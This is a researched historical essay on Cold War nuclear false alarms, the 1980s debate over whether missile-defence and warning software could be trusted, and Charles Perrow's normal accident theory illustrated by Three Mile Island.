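# Nuclear Near-Misses, Organisational Accident Theory and the Early Study of AI Accidents

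## False warnings of nuclear attack and how the warning systems worked

Since the early decades of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have used radars, satellites and computers to watch constantly for a nuclear missile attack. Several times these systems reported an attack that nobody had launched. In every known case, people recognised the mistake before anyone fired a missile. During the 1980s and 1990s, computer scientists, sociologists and political scientists studied such episodes to ask whether any organisation can run such a dangerous technology safely. From about 2014, writers on autonomous weapons and artificial intelligence (AI) began using their theories.

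Four terms recur in that debate. A false alarm is a warning of an attack or fault that does not exist. A near-miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but did not, because of a safeguard, someone's judgement or chance. Some false alarms are therefore near-misses, though people disagree about how close a given alarm came to disaster. An organisational accident is one explained by how an organisation designs, runs and supervises a technology, rather than by one broken part or one person's error. Learned systems, such as today's language models, get their behaviour from training on data or reward. The Cold War warning computers instead followed rules that programmers wrote.

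### From satellite to president

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of two senators who investigated the American system's failures for the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor shortly after launch, and ground radars then tracked the missile. Computers and communication links carried the results to four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US–Canadian headquarters inside a Colorado mountain; the Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which controlled the nuclear bombers; a command centre in the Pentagon; and that centre's alternate in Maryland. Data from the satellites and from the newest radars for detecting submarine-launched missiles went directly to all four posts. All other data went to NORAD, which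 analysed it and passed on the result. Officers at the other three posts therefore had two displays of a submarine-launched attack, one fed directly by the sensors and one by NORAD.

Heat detectors and radars work on different physical principles, so something that triggers a false alarm in one should not trigger one in the other. The rule that both kinds of sensor must confirm an attack is called dual phenomenology, and following it takes time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the computer scientist Alan Borning's *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (1987), radar could take up to 15 minutes after launch to detect a missile, about halfway through its flight.

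Submarines can fire from much closer. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a spent rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine missile launched off Oregon. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, took the warning call. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* records that he wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) estimates that a president facing a larger attack would have perhaps ten minutes to decide.

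The hurry came from launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once there is proof that it happened. Borning explains that planners took an interest in launch on warning because missiles had grown accurate enough to threaten even hardened silos, and an attacker would waste warheads on silos that were already empty. The danger is that a false alarm can trigger a launch. Odom saw this at the time, and in a June 1980 memorandum, *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies*, he urged measures that would let the president respond at a time of his choosing, "not in the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD". Both countries still kept the option of launching on warning when Kimball (2019) reviewed their policies in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*.

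Between the sensors and the president stood a ladder of three telephone conferences. The counts are those of Hart and Goldwater.

| Conference | Who took part | Purpose | Number, 1979 to mid-1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluate a sensor reading or ambiguous data | 3,703 routine, and 147 on possible threats to North America |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judge the threat and order first steps to protect the forces | 4 |
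| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | Deal with a threat that persists | None |

Doubtful readings were therefore routine, and about eight a month might have meant an attack on North America. The designers had accepted this because a satellite sensitive enough to catch every launch also responds to natural sources of heat, and people have to tell the two apart.

### The moon and the test data

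On 5 October 1960 NORAD's system reported a massive Soviet missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty. A radar at Thule, Greenland, had picked up the rising moon. No part had broken, but Borning notes that nobody had thought about the moon when specifying how the system should act. According to *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive collection of declassified documents with commentary, the staff quickly understood that the report was false. They did not yet have the satellites that later provided a cross-check, the first of which went into orbit in 1970.

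The alarm of 9 November 1979 was harder to dismiss, because the screens showed a realistic attack. Displays at several command posts showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The conference ended the alarm after officers checked the satellites and radars that supplied the displays and found that they were working normally and had detected nothing.

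According to the National Security Archive, NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation crossed into the live warning display for reasons that nobody established. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be replicated. Press reports blamed a technician for loading a training tape by mistake, and many later accounts repeat this explanation, but the declassified record is less clear about the cause.

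Accounts also differ on how far the alert went. Kimball writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. But Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, told President Carter in a secret memorandum that nobody ordered any US nuclear force to a higher state of alert. Brown also wrote in the memorandum, which Odom (1979) forwarded under the title *NORAD False Alarm*, that officers noticed anomalies within 60 seconds and that the conference judged the attack spurious in under six minutes. He had an interest in reassuring the president, but his version deserves more weight than later retellings because he wrote it within a fortnight, with the reports in front of him. Accounts differ less on the duration. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way.

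The date of Brzezinski's night call is also disputed. Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report first 250 and then 2,200 Soviet missiles, and called off the alarm a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, but Kimball moved it to June 1980 after the release of further documents. The time of the call supports the June date, since the MIT researcher Geoffrey Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that the November alarm started shortly before nine in the morning.

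Whatever caused the simulation to appear on the live screens in November 1979, NORAD had chosen to test on its operational computers. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen the risk and asked for a separate test computer, but had been refused for lack of funds. An account of the false warning as an organisational accident would begin with that refusal.

### One chip in June 1980

The next alarms came from filler messages that NORAD sent constantly to the other command posts to show that the lines were open. These messages had the same format as a report of a real attack, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A machine called a communications multiplexer assembled them. When one of its integrated circuits failed, it began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so that 000 might become 002 or 200 and the message became a properly formatted report of an attack.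 Borning points out that the messages carried none of the standard checks for corrupted data and that NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its own officers could not see the error.

At about 2:26 a.m. Eastern time on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and eighteen seconds later it showed many more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. The SAC duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack. The screen cleared, then showed intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon's display then showed submarine-launched missiles.

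Air Force personnel told Hart and Goldwater that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were seeing different attacks. The Pentagon duty officer then called a threat assessment conference, the next level up, to close the incident and make sure everybody knew there was no threat. That conference had its own routine procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off from Hawaii after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack.

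Borning describes an alert that ended after three minutes and 12 seconds. NORAD's declassified chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*, covers the 32 minutes from the first threatening display to the end of the conference. The chronology is the better source. It shows that people knew early that the warning was false but still took half an hour to stand the system down. It also lists a smaller version of the same fault on 28 May, six days earlier.

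After the first alarm, NORAD put its computers back into the same configuration to try to find the fault, and on 6 June the false missile warnings recurred. SAC crews started their engines a second time. A White House memorandum from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), noted that the episode had not escalated to a threat assessment conference.

Investigators settled on the 46-cent chip as the cause, though they were not wholly certain. In July, Brown told a surprised Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. Engineers also removed missile counts from the filler message and added an error check. NORAD got a display of its outgoing messages, and SAC's duty officers received instructions to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feed under most conditions. The congressional auditors at GAO later put the cost of fixing the chip,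 the test procedures and the facilities at over $16 million.

Hart and Goldwater also noted that four Air Force commands shared the management of missile warning, and that the military bought its warning computers under the same rules as its payroll computers. The senators called this disturbing, although they found no evidence that the divided management had contributed to the June alarms.

### The Soviet and Russian alarms

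Borning wrote in 1987 that he had been unable to find out whether Soviet warning systems had failed in similar ways. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system had falsely reported the launch of several missiles from the United States. Forden attributes the false alarm to sunlight glinting off high clouds. The satellites watched the edge of the Earth, where a rising missile would stand out against black space and reflections from clouds and snow should cause little trouble. But that night the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way that made the glint as strong as possible.

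The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, refused to pass the alert to his superiors. They had told him repeatedly to expect a massive strike, and he said later that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". His reasoning was sound, but it depended on the number of missiles displayed. Forden thinks that if the glint had looked like hundreds of launches, it might have led to a Soviet launch. The false alarm came at a time when Soviet leaders believed Washington was seeking the strategic superiority for a possible first strike, according to a declassified American review quoted in The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015). The same article claims that only Petrov stopped a retaliatory launch, which goes further than the evidence. That evidence is largely his own interviews, and it doesn't show what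 the officers above him would have done with the report. The Soviet Union later launched satellites into a different orbit, apparently to get a second angle of view free of sun glint.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. The scientists had given notice of the launch, but to the radar technicians the rocket's path resembled that of an American submarine-launched missile meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind their radars. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated his nuclear briefcase, which connects a Russian president with his military advisers, for the first time. Forden writes that Russia was poised for a few moments to launch a full-scale attack. He also infers that Yeltsin's display must have shown no massive attack coming, because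 Russian satellites still had the American missile fields in continuous view. If he is right, a second kind of sensor showed Yeltsin no massive attack, as one had shown the Americans in 1979, and the danger was smaller than Forden's account of a Russia poised to launch suggests.

### Safe or lucky

Brown told Carter that the false alarm of November 1979 was on balance reassuring, since people and redundant sensors had caught the error before it could spread. Hart and Goldwater wrote of June 1980 that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people had corrected the electronics' error. Even Borning, a critic of reliance on computers, agreed that the United States had not come close to launching its missiles, but he doubted that officers would dismiss a warning so readily in a crisis.

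Others attributed the harmless outcomes to luck. GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Wright asks what would have happened if sensors had picked up a real Soviet launch during one of the alarms. This was plausible because the Soviet Union was test-firing 50 to 60 missiles a year, and one of its training launches had led to a threat assessment conference in March 1980. The political scientist Scott Sagan later treated the false warnings as symptoms of deeper faults in the organisations that ran the system. The fact that every alarm ended harmlessly does not establish whether the system was safe or lucky, because the record would be the same in either case.

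## Computer scientists who argued that untestable software could not be trusted

In the mid-1980s several computer scientists asked what evidence could show that a warning system was safe and had not avoided disaster just by luck. They argued that people can trust complex software only after long use in the conditions where it has to work, and that nobody can use software meant for a nuclear war in this way.

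The computer scientists had in mind the existing warning network and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on shooting down Soviet missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan proposed SDI, nicknamed "Star Wars", in March 1983, saying that he wanted to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The United States never built the defences. According to Borning, they would have had to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, which left almost no time for people to make decisions. A Pentagon study team expected the software to have between 6 and 10 million lines.

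### Why spare parts and laboratory tests fall short

Borning accepted that engineers could do much better than NORAD's old computers, but he asked whether even the best engineering would be good enough for a machine whose failure could help start a nuclear war. He listed the sources of failure as faulty specifications, hardware breakdowns, hardware design errors, software design errors, coding errors, and human error in running the system. Many failures combined several of these.

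He considered errors in the specification the most harmful. A specification states what a system should do in every circumstance, so its writers have to describe the outside world, and for a very complex system they cannot foresee everything that might happen. Nobody had thought of the moon before the 1960 alarm, for example, and the Gemini V spacecraft came down 100 miles from its target because a programmer had left out the Earth's motion around the sun. Better programming tools help people turn a specification into a program correctly, but they cannot find what the specification omits.

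The usual defence against broken parts is redundancy, meaning spares that take over from a faulty part or outvote it. Borning pointed out that the spares make the system more complex and add new ways to fail. The first space shuttle carried four main computers running the same software, and a fifth running a different system as a backup. When programmers fixed a timing error, their repair created a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would start out of step, a fault that a single computer could not have had. This happened just before the first launch and delayed it.

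Redundancy also fails when one event disables all the spares at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In 1975 a fire in one cable tray at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled a large number of redundant safety systems. If two safeguards fail independently, each once in a thousand demands, both will fail together once in a million. But if a shared cause disables both once in ten thousand demands, joint failure is about a hundred times more likely. Borning therefore advised scepticism about very low failure rates calculated by assuming independence.

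Borning found a similar fault in a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin to launch some 50 missiles on the evidence of infrared satellites alone. Garwin calculated how rarely electrical noise would match a secret launch code. Even a thousand stray signals a minute, he wrote, would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning thought the calculation was correct but very misleading, because it left out everything else that might go wrong. For instance, the plan gave up dual phenomenology. Garwin also wanted to launch the missiles unarmed and arm them in flight, but the Soviet Union might have seen them and fired back anyway.

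Simulations and laboratory tests can't fill such gaps, since designers test for the circumstances they have thought of. Real use exposes the others, sometimes after years. The designers of the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, intended that no single hardware fault should bring down the whole network, yet one did in October 1980, after several years of operation. In a warning system, routine use will quickly expose a mistake like the one about the moon. But the system must also work in a crisis, with both sides' forces on high alert, and as far as Borning could find out, nobody had ever tried the American and Soviet systems under those conditions. Testing them properly would have required the two countries to live through many such crises.

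People also interpret errors differently in a crisis. Borning retold an example from a book by the political scientist Paul Bracken. One night in November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, 100 Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were actually a flock of swans, the fighters were escorting the Syrian president, the bomber had suffered a mechanical failure, and the fleet was on a scheduled exercise. An American general reportedly feared that the four reports together would set off NATO's war plan, which at the time consisted of one all-out nuclear strike against the Soviets.

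### What a proof of correctness proves

Mathematical proof might supply the confidence that testing could not. Since the 1960s some researchers had been trying to prove programs correct, much as one proves a theorem. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) had already doubted that programming should imitate mathematics in this way. In a paper for a 1985 symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Brian Cantwell Smith, a researcher at Xerox and Stanford, asked what such a proof would establish about a nuclear warning system.

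Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, distinguished the program, the world in which it acts, and the model, a simplified picture of the world on which the programmer bases the program. Some traffic lights, for example, detect vehicles by the metal in them, so their model of traffic leaves out bicycles. Every model has to omit things, because nobody could calculate with a complete one. But the computer acts on the real world, including the parts the model omits.

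A proof of correctness compares a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. Smith illustrated the weakness with a program for factoring a number C, whose specification requires numbers A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer writes the program, proves that it meets the specification, and gives it the number 14, expecting 2 and 7. It returns 1 and 14. The proof contains no error, because 1 × 14 is 14, but the specification did not express what the programmer wanted. If the programmer adds that neither A nor B may equal 1, the program could return −1 and −14 and still meet the specification.

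Smith thought that calling a program "correct" because it had been proved to match its specification was somewhere between misleading and immoral. He proposed the term "relative consistency", since the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He valued the work, because attempting a proof forces people to state their model clearly, which exposes many ordinary bugs. But no theory covered how well the model fit the world. A proof of the 1960 warning program would have compared it with a specification that left out the moon. Simulation has the same limit, because programmers also build the simulated battle from a model.

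People work from partial models too, and Smith did not claim that they were more accurate than machines. Armies expect soldiers to use judgement when their orders do not fit the situation, and punish some acts even when a soldier was following orders. That judgement takes time, so a person with a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe worried Smith as much as a computer in the same position. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later made a similar point to Smith's about specifications, writing in a column quoted by egdaylight that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

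### Parnas's resignation essays

David Parnas had worked on software engineering for more than 20 years and had often advised the American military. In June 1985 he resigned from the Pentagon's panel on computing for SDI and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He wrote that his reasons were technical and that he had never objected to defence work as such.

Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with the difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe most traditional products, so a small change in input causes a small change in output. A slightly heavier load bends a bridge slightly further, and an engineer who has tested the bridge at two loads can calculate what happens between them. Digital systems jump between separate states, and changing one digit may change the result completely. Engineers can test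 such a system exhaustively if it has few states. Computer hardware has a great many, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits, which engineers can test completely.

Software is not continuous, has little repetition, and has far more states than anyone can test. Just thirty independent yes-or-no settings allow over a billion combinations. Parnas supported dividing a program into small modules and analysing each one, and using logic where other engineers use continuous mathematics. But the modules interact in more ways than a person can keep in mind, and the logical description of a real program was often harder to understand than the program. He did not expect better technology to remove this difference between software and other engineering products.

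All software has this problem, yet people use much of it successfully. Parnas therefore described six features of the missile-defence software that made it worse than other software.

| Feature of the SDI software | Why it mattered, according to Parnas |
|---|---|
| Nobody could know the behaviour of enemy missiles and decoys before the battle | Programmers have to make assumptions about targets, and the enemy could change them on the day |
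| The enemy might destroy or jam any part of the network | Programs that survive damage had succeeded only where failures were rare, predictable and independent, with spare capacity and flexible deadlines |
| Nobody could test the system realistically before its first use | No one had ever installed a large system without such tests, and even tested aircraft software showed new faults in battle |
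| The war would be too short for people to intervene or repair the program | Software becomes reliable through repairs in the field, and the Navy flew programmers to its ships by helicopter for this purpose |
| The computers had strict deadlines but an unknown amount of work | Programmers plan for the heaviest possible load, and here they could not work it out |
| Many sensors and weapons would have their own software, which different teams would keep changing | Difficulty grows with the size of a system and with the number of parts that people can change separately |

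In 1977 two Navy research centres asked Parnas to test the methods that academics recommended by rebuilding an existing Navy program with them. They expected the work to take two to four years, but it was still going on in 1985. The methods reduced errors but did not eliminate them. They also depended on experience with similar systems, and Parnas saw no body of experience with anything like SDI.

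Proving programs correct could not replace that experience. The programs that Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and carried out neat mathematical tasks. Nobody could write a specification for SDI that was worth proving a program against, because so much depended on what the enemy did. The software also had to keep working after an attack destroyed some of its equipment. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions.

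Parnas was harsher about AI, and he separated two meanings of the term. AI-1 meant getting computers to solve any problem that had previously required human intelligence. Some of this work impressed him, but he found no general technique in it that programmers could apply to missile defence. AI-2 meant rule-based programming, in which researchers asked human experts for their rules of thumb and wrote these into a program. The experts' rules turned out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. When the program met a case it could not handle, its developers added another rule. Parnas thought the resulting program was usually poorly understood and hard to predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly organised conventional software, because "one never knows when the program will fail".

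Parnas described ordinary programming as trial and error too, but he objected that AI-2 researchers accepted this as the proper way to build a program, while other programmers at least looked for a structure they could analyse. He had read a paper reporting that the one expert system everybody cited, a program for configuring VAX computers, had become a maintenance nightmare. His criticism applies to rule-based programs in any use, though mistakes do less harm where people can correct them afterwards. Parnas also thought SDI might have no experts to copy, because he doubted that any human being could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

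### The campaign against military AI

Many of the critics had links to Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), an organisation in Palo Alto, California. Smith listed it as an affiliation, and Borning thanked its members for their help. CPSR also criticised the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA proposed in 1983. DARPA wanted to use AI to build a robot vehicle for reconnaissance and attack, an automated assistant for fighter pilots, and a system that would advise commanders in battle and send out their orders.

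CPSR published an assessment of the programme, and DARPA's director wrote a reply. Borning himself objected that a rule-based battle adviser would probably give useful answers only in situations its developers had foreseen when they wrote the rules. Computers of that time also lacked the common sense to detect when they had exceeded their limits. As sensors delivered more data and commanders had less time, people would have fewer chances to detect this themselves.

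Jon Jacky, another critic, took the case to the general public. He believes his June 1985 article in *The Atlantic* was the first in a popular publication to explain that software would be a serious problem for SDI. In December, *Scientific American* published *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, in which Lin (1985) argued that reliable software for the purpose might be impossible. A later collection of Jacky's writings, *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, also includes a 1987 book chapter on Strategic Computing. The chapter is partly a history of DARPA, which had done much to launch American computer science, and partly a complaint that a generous sponsor of general research had turned militant. Jacky accused computer scientists who defended the programme of rationalising and evading the criticism. He was plainly a campaigner, and Borning mentions a more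 favourable assessment of Strategic Computing by the computer scientist Mark Stefik.

### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were passing off a political position as computer science. His reply survives in archived drafts from 1985, which still contain his notes to himself to cut and move passages. The drafts show how he argued, but he might have changed a good deal before publishing them.

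In the July draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), McCarthy wrote that no law of computer science prevented people from making even the most complex program reliable. He argued that the critics could not know how difficult the SDI software would be, because nobody had yet chosen the sensors and weapons it would control. Programmers already wrote software for emergencies too dangerous or expensive to stage as tests. For SDI, they could simulate battles more demanding than a real one and prove parts of the program correct.

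His best example was AT&T's program for electronic telephone switching. He wrote that it worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. He gave its length as about ten million instructions in July and as close to 50 million lines in an August draft, *Statement on SDI* (1985), so the comparison was loose. In a December draft with the same title, he added that programming errors had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had. He proposed a survey to check this, since his impressions came only from reading newspapers.

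The telephone program is good evidence that a very large program can work without a complete rehearsal. But telephone callers do not try to defeat the exchange, and its engineers can repair it the next day. In *"Star Wars" Revisited*, a guide for teaching the controversy, Bowyer (2002) compared several systems on six properties that make software harder to design and test. SDI had all six. Telephone switching fully had only one, the need to respond in real time. Simulation and proof do not remove SDI's disadvantage because, as Smith argued, both check a program against somebody's model of a Soviet attack. McCarthy partly recognised this problem and wrote that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainties in the models.

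He also argued that a defence did not have to be perfect to deter an attack. This is persuasive if the aim is to make a Soviet planner less certain of success, but much less so if the aim is Reagan's. The argument also covers only the failure to stop every missile, and a defence that stopped most of them could still respond to a false alarm. Borning worried that a false alarm during a crisis might activate the defences and, through their links to the rest of the nuclear forces, start a series of alerts on both sides.

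### The Eastport group's design

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, gave a more technical answer in its December 1985 report, *Summer Study 1985*. It concluded that technology of the next several years could produce the software, provided that designers planned the whole defence around it. The panel agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that there were fairly rigid limits on the complexity programmers could manage, and that no one should expect a "magic bullet" from AI or program verification. Richard Lipton, one of the 1979 critics of verification, was a member.

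The model design in an earlier official study gave every sensor and weapon all the information that might be relevant to it. Contractors had followed that study closely and had treated the software as something to add once they had chosen the weapons. The Eastport group preferred to organise satellites into local battle groups that would coordinate closely only where they had to, for instance to combine two sensors' views of one target. Two battle groups might then waste shots on the same missile, but the panel calculated that preventing this through tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent and made the system much harder to build and test.

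The group also used this design to answer doubts about testing. Its members admitted that nobody could test the whole defence short of a war, but the same was true of the American offensive missiles, which the military trusted. If a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can expect roughly the same rate in war, because one missile's failure does not generally cause another's. A thousand such missiles should score about 800 hits, and chance would rarely shift the total by more than a few dozen. The group argued that tests on small parts of a loosely coordinated defence would likewise indicate how the whole would perform.

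Borning disputed this reasoning's assumption that the battle stations would be independent. A station working mostly alone would have to do everything that the whole system did, so its software would be no simpler. The stations would also still affect each other, because they would need to exchange some data, and the debris and noise from one station's weapons would confuse another's sensors. If all the stations run the same software, they also share its errors, and an attack that triggers one error could disable them all at once, however well each did in its trials.

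CPSR sponsored a public debate between the two sides at MIT in 1985. Parnas and the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum faced Danny Cohen, who chaired the panel, and Charles Seitz, who had done much of the work on its report. Parnas said that nobody could test the system, and Seitz replied that engineers could build it. Bowyer judged from the presentations that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz had not refuted him. That judgement may be fair to Seitz's talk, but the panel's report did address testing, although its answer relied on an independence between the parts that nobody had demonstrated. *SDI Debate at Stanford* (Caulkins, 1985), a CPSR member's account, describes another debate on the same question in December 1985, with Parnas and Garwin among the speakers.

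### Trust before first use

Parnas's point about discrete states and Smith's about models apply to all software, including the telephone program that McCarthy admired. People depend on such programs every day, so neither point is enough to show that a program is untrustworthy. The two points do explain why trust has to come from use. Programmers release an imperfect program, users run into its faults, and programmers fix them until faults become rare.

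SDI would have had no such period of use. An enemy would have chosen the conditions of its first real trial, and nobody could have repaired it before the war was over. Parnas's reasons support the claim that nobody could have had good grounds for relying on the software, even though it might have worked the first time. McCarthy's drafts do not refute that claim. Parnas sometimes went further and wrote as if the software were impossible to build, and McCarthy was right that no principle of computer science rules out building it.

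Everyday use tested the warning network of the 1980s more fully than it could test SDI, but less fully than it tested the telephone exchanges. The network ran every day, and its operators found and repaired faults such as the failed chip of June 1980. But daily use could not show how the computers, the officers and the alerted forces of two countries would affect each other in a confrontation. Borning thought the greatest danger was several errors and alerts coming together during a crisis, much more than one broken part. He noted that researchers had described the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as a "normal accident", one that nobody anticipates, in a complex system where each event quickly forces the next. He thought the description also suited the command of nuclear weapons.

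## Perrow's case that some systems will fail however well they are run

The term "normal accident" comes from the American sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for President Carter's commission on the accident. In his book *Normal Accidents* (1984, new edition 1999), he compared that accident with others in aviation, shipping, chemical plants and other industries. He argued that in some systems, small failures will sooner or later combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Good equipment, training and management can make this rarer but cannot rule it out. Perrow's claim covered whole plants, including the people who run them, while Parnas and Borning argued only that nobody could test certain software well enough to rely on it.

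Perrow calls these accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in such systems, even if they are rare. As he put it, "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" (quoted in a summary for students in Ohio University's *Book Review*).

### From a failed part to a failed system

Perrow divided a system into four levels. A part is the smallest piece, such as a valve. A unit is a group of parts that does one job, such as a steam generator. Several units make up a subsystem, such as a power station's secondary cooling system, and the system is the whole power station. Perrow called an event an incident if the damage stayed within a part or a unit, and an accident if the damage reached a subsystem or the whole system and disrupted the system's output.

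Perrow then divided accidents by how their failures connect. In a component failure accident, the harm follows a route that the designers anticipated, as when a dam gives way and floods the valley below. In a system accident, his other name for a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and no manual or training course covered. Both kinds start with broken equipment or human mistakes. In *Normal Accidents* and a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he accepted that component failure accidents are preventable and far more common than system accidents.

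### Complexity, coupling and the chart

Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. Perrow's signs of it include feedback loops, equipment that serves two purposes at once, instruments that measure indirectly, and processes that people only partly understand. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier stage, so a fault can spread to a seemingly unrelated part of the plant. The opposite is a linear system such as an assembly line, where a fault in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

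The other property is tight coupling, meaning there is little slack and one event quickly forces the next. Steps cannot be delayed, they have to happen in a fixed order, and the only substitutes are those the designers provided. Some reactors are much more tightly coupled than others. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two or three minutes, while other designs gave operators 15 or 30 minutes.

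Perrow put the two properties on a chart with four quarters.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, nuclear weapons, military early warning, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

A dam is tightly coupled, because nobody can isolate a failure once it starts, but engineers can understand what is happening. A university is complex, and its parts constantly affect each other in surprising ways, but the surprises rarely spread because it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision next term. Perrow expected system accidents mainly in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, which include the warning networks Borning studied. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence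 Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, later added AI models to Perrow's chart.

A system's complexity and coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less complex and less tightly coupled when controllers gained the technology and rules to keep aircraft in separate narrow lanes, which gave them time to act on a mistake with one aircraft before it affected another. Perrow thought most industries had made similar changes as they gained experience.

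### Three Mile Island

The accident happened on 28 March 1979 in the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Water in a primary loop carried heat out of the reactor core. Water in a separate secondary loop took up this heat and turned to steam, which drove the turbine. Perrow counted four failures, all within the first thirteen seconds.

1. About a cup of water leaked from the equipment that purified the secondary water. This probably caused a false signal that stopped the secondary loop's pumps.
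2. Emergency pumps started, but they pushed against two valves that workers had left shut after maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this, and the operators took eight minutes to find out.
3. Pressure rose in the primary loop and a relief valve opened, as it should. It then stuck open, and cooling water kept escaping.
4. A light on the control panel indicated that the relief valve had closed. The light was actually wired to show only that the valve had received the signal to close.

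The reactor shut down automatically, but the radioactive material in a core keeps producing heat for days. The relief valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out about a third of the cooling water.

Other pumps began forcing cold water into the core. The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank that normally holds water in its lower half and steam in its upper half. The steam cushions the pipes against shocks, which can break them if the tank fills with water, so the operators had learned to keep it from filling. Their instruments showed the tank filling up while the pressure in the reactor fell, which made little sense to them. No instrument measured the water level in the core, and steam forming there made the other readings misleading. The operators thought the core had enough water, so they cut the emergency injection to about half, and more than half of the core melted.

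Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains why the control room operators did not work out sooner what was wrong. So many alarms were sounding that they had to turn some off. The computer's printout fell an hour and a half behind. When an instrument recorded a sharp pressure spike from a hydrogen explosion, they blamed the instrument, and other instruments really were faulty. The first person to see what was wrong arrived about two hours into the accident. Perrow thought that without him the whole core might have melted and broken through the building around it.

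### Why Perrow refused to call it operator error

The President's Commission named the operators' actions as the major cause. Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, also blamed the operators and argued that only one piece of equipment had failed. Perrow thought this explanation suited the industry. A company can retrain its operators and replace a valve, but if the design as a whole is at fault, people may ask whether to keep the technology.

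Perrow called most of the mistakes "retrospective errors", meaning decisions that people saw were wrong only after they understood the accident. The operators had to decide whether to reduce the injection before they could know what kind of leak they had, and experts disagreed about the right choice. In September 1977 a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*, the two plants' responses were almost identical for the first 20 minutes, until an operator at Davis-Besse realised what was happening. His reactor was also running at only nine percent of capacity.

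An engineer at Babcock and Wilcox then proposed warning every plant with this equipment not to cut back too early. His memo stalled because colleagues feared that operators who followed it would overfill the pressurizer. The company sent the warning out after Three Mile Island. Within months the new instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the revised version was closer to the old instructions.

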